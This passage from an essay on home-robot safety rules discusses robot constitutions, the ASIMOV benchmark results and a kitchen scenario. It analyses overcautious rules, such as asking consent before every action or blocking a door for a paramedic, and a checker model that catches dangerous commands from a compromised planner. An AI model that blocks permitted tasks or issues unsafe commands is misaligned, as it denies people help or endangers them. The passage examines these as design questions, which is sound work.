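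Two generated rules would cause problems in the example household. One forbids touching door handles without adult supervision, which would stop the robot from letting a paramedic in. Sermanet and colleagues point out that a healthcare establishment might want this rule, and they recommend that people edit the constitution for each setting. The other rule requires the robot to "obtain consent before performing any actions". Taken literally, this would make the robot ask before picking up each cup.

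### What a text or video test cannot show

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version, ASIMOV-2.0. In one scene, which could come from the example household, a three-year-old has a pill in his mouth from his grandmother's pill case. The model has to name the likely injury and its severity, then judge whether telling the grandmother would reduce the risk.

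| Task | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the likely injury | 319 written scenes | 92.3% correct, on average, for three leading models |
| Judge how an action affects the risk | The same scenes | 74% correct for the best model |
| Judge how severe the injury would be after the action | The same scenes | 66% correct for the best model |
| Find the last moment to prevent an injury | 287 generated videos | Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average |
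| Respect the robot's physical limits | 164 generated images | Models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models were far better at recognising danger than at deciding what to do about it, and a home robot needs to do both. They also did worse with video than with text, with accuracy at recognising risks falling by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. These models are now a year old and newer ones are probably better, but the method still has the same limits.

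The questions are also simpler than real situations. Jindal and colleagues removed scenes on which their human raters disagreed, and videos in which the raters' choices of the last safe moment varied by more than about a second. That makes the answers reliable, but it removes the cases in which a robot would most need to ask someone. A video also doesn't show how hard the robot is gripping an arm, whether a floor is slippery, or what happens while the robot is deciding what to do. In 0.75 seconds, a child running at two metres per second covers 1.5 metres, which is enough to reach the hob.

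A constitution, like KnowNo's guarantee, covers only which action a robot chooses, so a robot may correctly decide to hand someone tea and still spill it.

The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, addresses deferral more directly. Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that it tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe requests to its control software, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for a human when it is uncertain. Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to a separate technical report for the results.

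*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the company's newest planning model stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only when the area was clear. This is the developer's own claim, and the behaviour suits a factory better than a small kitchen, where the robot might never start. The model also had trouble tracking its progress through a task, which a robot must do to follow a rule such as "turn off the hob when the fish is done". It identified which fifth of the task it had reached only 57.4% of the time, although Hansen and Xu report that this beat competing models.

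### Independent evaluations and DeepMind's current view

*LEASH* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, introduces RoboRisk, a safety benchmark for robots that use a general AI model to plan. These robots worked smoothly in simulation but struggled in similar real scenes with people present, where they had to balance finishing the task against working with someone. This "Human-Presence Gap" suggests that good simulation results may be least informative about homes, where people are usually present. *LEASH* also proposes a safety layer that developers could add to nearly any such robot, with three checks that use the same safety policy as the planner.

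*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reviews existing benchmarks and finds none that measures how well real robots carry out the wishes of real users over repeated sessions. It recommends counting how often the robot asks for clarification and how often a person has to intervene. Both figures would be more useful to the resident than a score on written scenarios.

*ARC* (2026) calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because the benchmark doesn't address what a specific robot is authorised to do at a specific site. The paper proposes its own additional layers, which is a reason to treat its criticism with caution, but the objection is right. A test can show that a robot recognises that it should ask at the front door, but even a perfect score wouldn't establish whether the daughter may answer for her mother.

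Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues for safety layers, such as protective zones around people, that work even if the AI is wrong. A constitution can't be such a layer, because a model has to interpret it. Sermanet and colleagues hold that constitutions can't work alone and propose a separate "safety brain" that checks the main model's instructions. In a small trial, a checker with a constitution caught all seven dangerous driving commands from a compromised model. But the checker also caught all seven without a constitution, once the researchers had it reason step by step and reminded it that the situation was real.

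Google DeepMind is ambitious about robots but cautious about their reliability. In *What "Safe Robot" Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine a resident of a care home in 2036 asking a humanoid for a bath. They quote Jie Tan, a robotics director at the company, who thinks robots are five to ten years from being part of daily life. But they warn that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time would make 100 mistakes a day. They also say people must be able to predict a robot's behaviour before they can use it, which is a good argument for rules short enough to remember.

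### Writing one rule for a kitchen

Suppose the resident asks the robot to fry some fish. Her daughter has gone to the shops, and her six-year-old grandson is playing in the next room. The manufacturer's only rule for the robot is that it must ask before doing anything dangerous.

The first problem is the word "dangerous". Cutting a lemon, heating oil and carrying a glass dish can all injure someone. If the word covers every possible injury, the robot will ask about every step, but if it covers only probable injuries, the robot may never ask. The manufacturer could replace the word with a list, such as knives, hot oil and open flames, but that list would include a harmless butter knife and omit a tea towel lying next to the burner.

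The rule also needs exceptions. The resident has already asked for fried fish, so it is pointless to ask her whether the robot may heat the oil. The manufacturer adds "unless she has requested the task". Then her grandson comes in and drags a stool to the hob. She agreed to hot oil, but not beside a child, so the exception needs its own exception for changed circumstances. If ten yes-or-no facts matter, such as whether a child is present or whether the pan is hot, they can combine in $2^{10}$, or 1,024, ways, and nobody will write and check a rule for each.

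A second rule can conflict with the first. Suppose the robot must also never leave hot oil unattended. The resident is in her bedroom and can't hear the robot, so it has to leave the pan to ask her about the boy. If the two rules have similar weight, the robot could behave like Speedy and shuttle between the hob and the bedroom door. It would be sensible to turn off the heat, move the pan out of the boy's reach and then go to her, but neither rule includes those steps.

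Now suppose the boy stays in the next room but the oil starts to smoke. The rule restricts only what the robot does, so a robot that stands still and waits for an answer obeys it even if the kitchen catches fire. Adding Asimov's ban on harm through inaction would go too far. Frying and eating butter both carry some risk, so a robot that had to prevent all harm would soon be making the resident's everyday decisions. A narrower clause would let the robot act without asking when serious injury is imminent and an easily reversed step, such as turning off the heat, can prevent it.

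Even a well-written clause depends on facts the robot may not have. The robot might mistake smoke for steam, and no camera can show it that the boy is allergic to fish. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the case of a robot told to deliver a cake that is really a bomb. No constitution can help if the robot has no trustworthy information about what it is carrying. It can ask the boy's mother about allergies in advance, but it must treat a blank entry as "unknown", not "none".

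The manufacturer might try to avoid all this wording with a number, and have the robot ask whenever the chance of injury exceeds 1 in 10,000. That sounds strict. But if the robot performs 20 kitchen actions a day, each just below the limit, the expected number of injuries per year is

$$20 \times 365 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 0.73$$

or about one every 16 months. The resident may accept that risk for herself, as she did whenever she fried her own fish. She can't accept it for her grandson, and neither she nor his mother can accept the risk of fire for the neighbours. The manufacturer can estimate the risk but has no special authority to decide how much of it a family should live with, and ISO 13482 sets no single threshold. Public bodies have settled some narrower questions. Britain's Health and Safety Executive advises care homes to keep bath water no hotter than 44 °C, which puts an upper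 limit on "nice and toasty". Nobody has set a comparable limit for a robot frying fish near a child.

### Prohibitions, rankings and learned judgement

A manufacturer could handle the fish supper with a fixed prohibition, a set of ranked rules or a model trained on many examples. In the table, the assumed prohibition is a ban on hot oil, and the assumed ranking puts preventing imminent serious injury first, the resident's decisions second and finishing the task third.

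| What happens | Fixed prohibition | Ranked rules | Learned judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| She asks for fried fish | The robot refuses and offers to bake it | It fries the fish | It probably fries the fish |
| Her grandson drags a stool to the hob | There is no hot oil to reach | It turns off the heat if it recognises the danger | It may see what he is about to do before he climbs up |
| The oil smokes and nobody answers | This can't happen | It turns off the heat, then tells her | It probably turns off the heat, but nobody can be certain |

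The best argument for a prohibition is that it still works when the robot's judgement fails. The robot doesn't have to predict what the boy will do, and nobody can talk it into an exception. A laboratory can also test it fairly easily by asking for fried food in hundreds of different ways. But the prohibition also means that a woman who has fried fish for 60 years can no longer have it when she wants it, even when she is alone and understands the risk.

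Under ranked rules, a robot respects a person's choice until something more important is at stake. People can also read the ranking and dispute it in advance, which is difficult with a trained model. But the top rule has to be narrow. If it covered every possible injury, it would always override a person's decision to fry fish.

Learned judgement is the only one of the three that can deal with a danger nobody listed. A model trained on thousands of kitchens may recognise what a child with a stool is about to do, even though no committee would write a rule about stools. The ASIMOV results partly support this, since the model's judgements matched people's in 83.6% of cases without any written rules. Learned judgement can also make mistakes no cook would make, as with the banana, and the calibrated uncertainty of a system like KnowNo catches such errors only on average.

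A home robot should therefore use all three. A few prohibitions should cover acts that have terrible results and no good use in a home, such as pouring water on burning oil. A short ranking should decide what happens in an emergency. The learned model should recognise smoke, stools and children. It may make the robot stop or ask sooner than the rules require, but it should never permit what they forbid. The resident should be able to change the rules that protect only her. For example, she could allow frying when she is alone. Whenever her grandson is in the house, the robot should keep hot oil off the hob unless his mother has agreed and an adult is in the kitchen.
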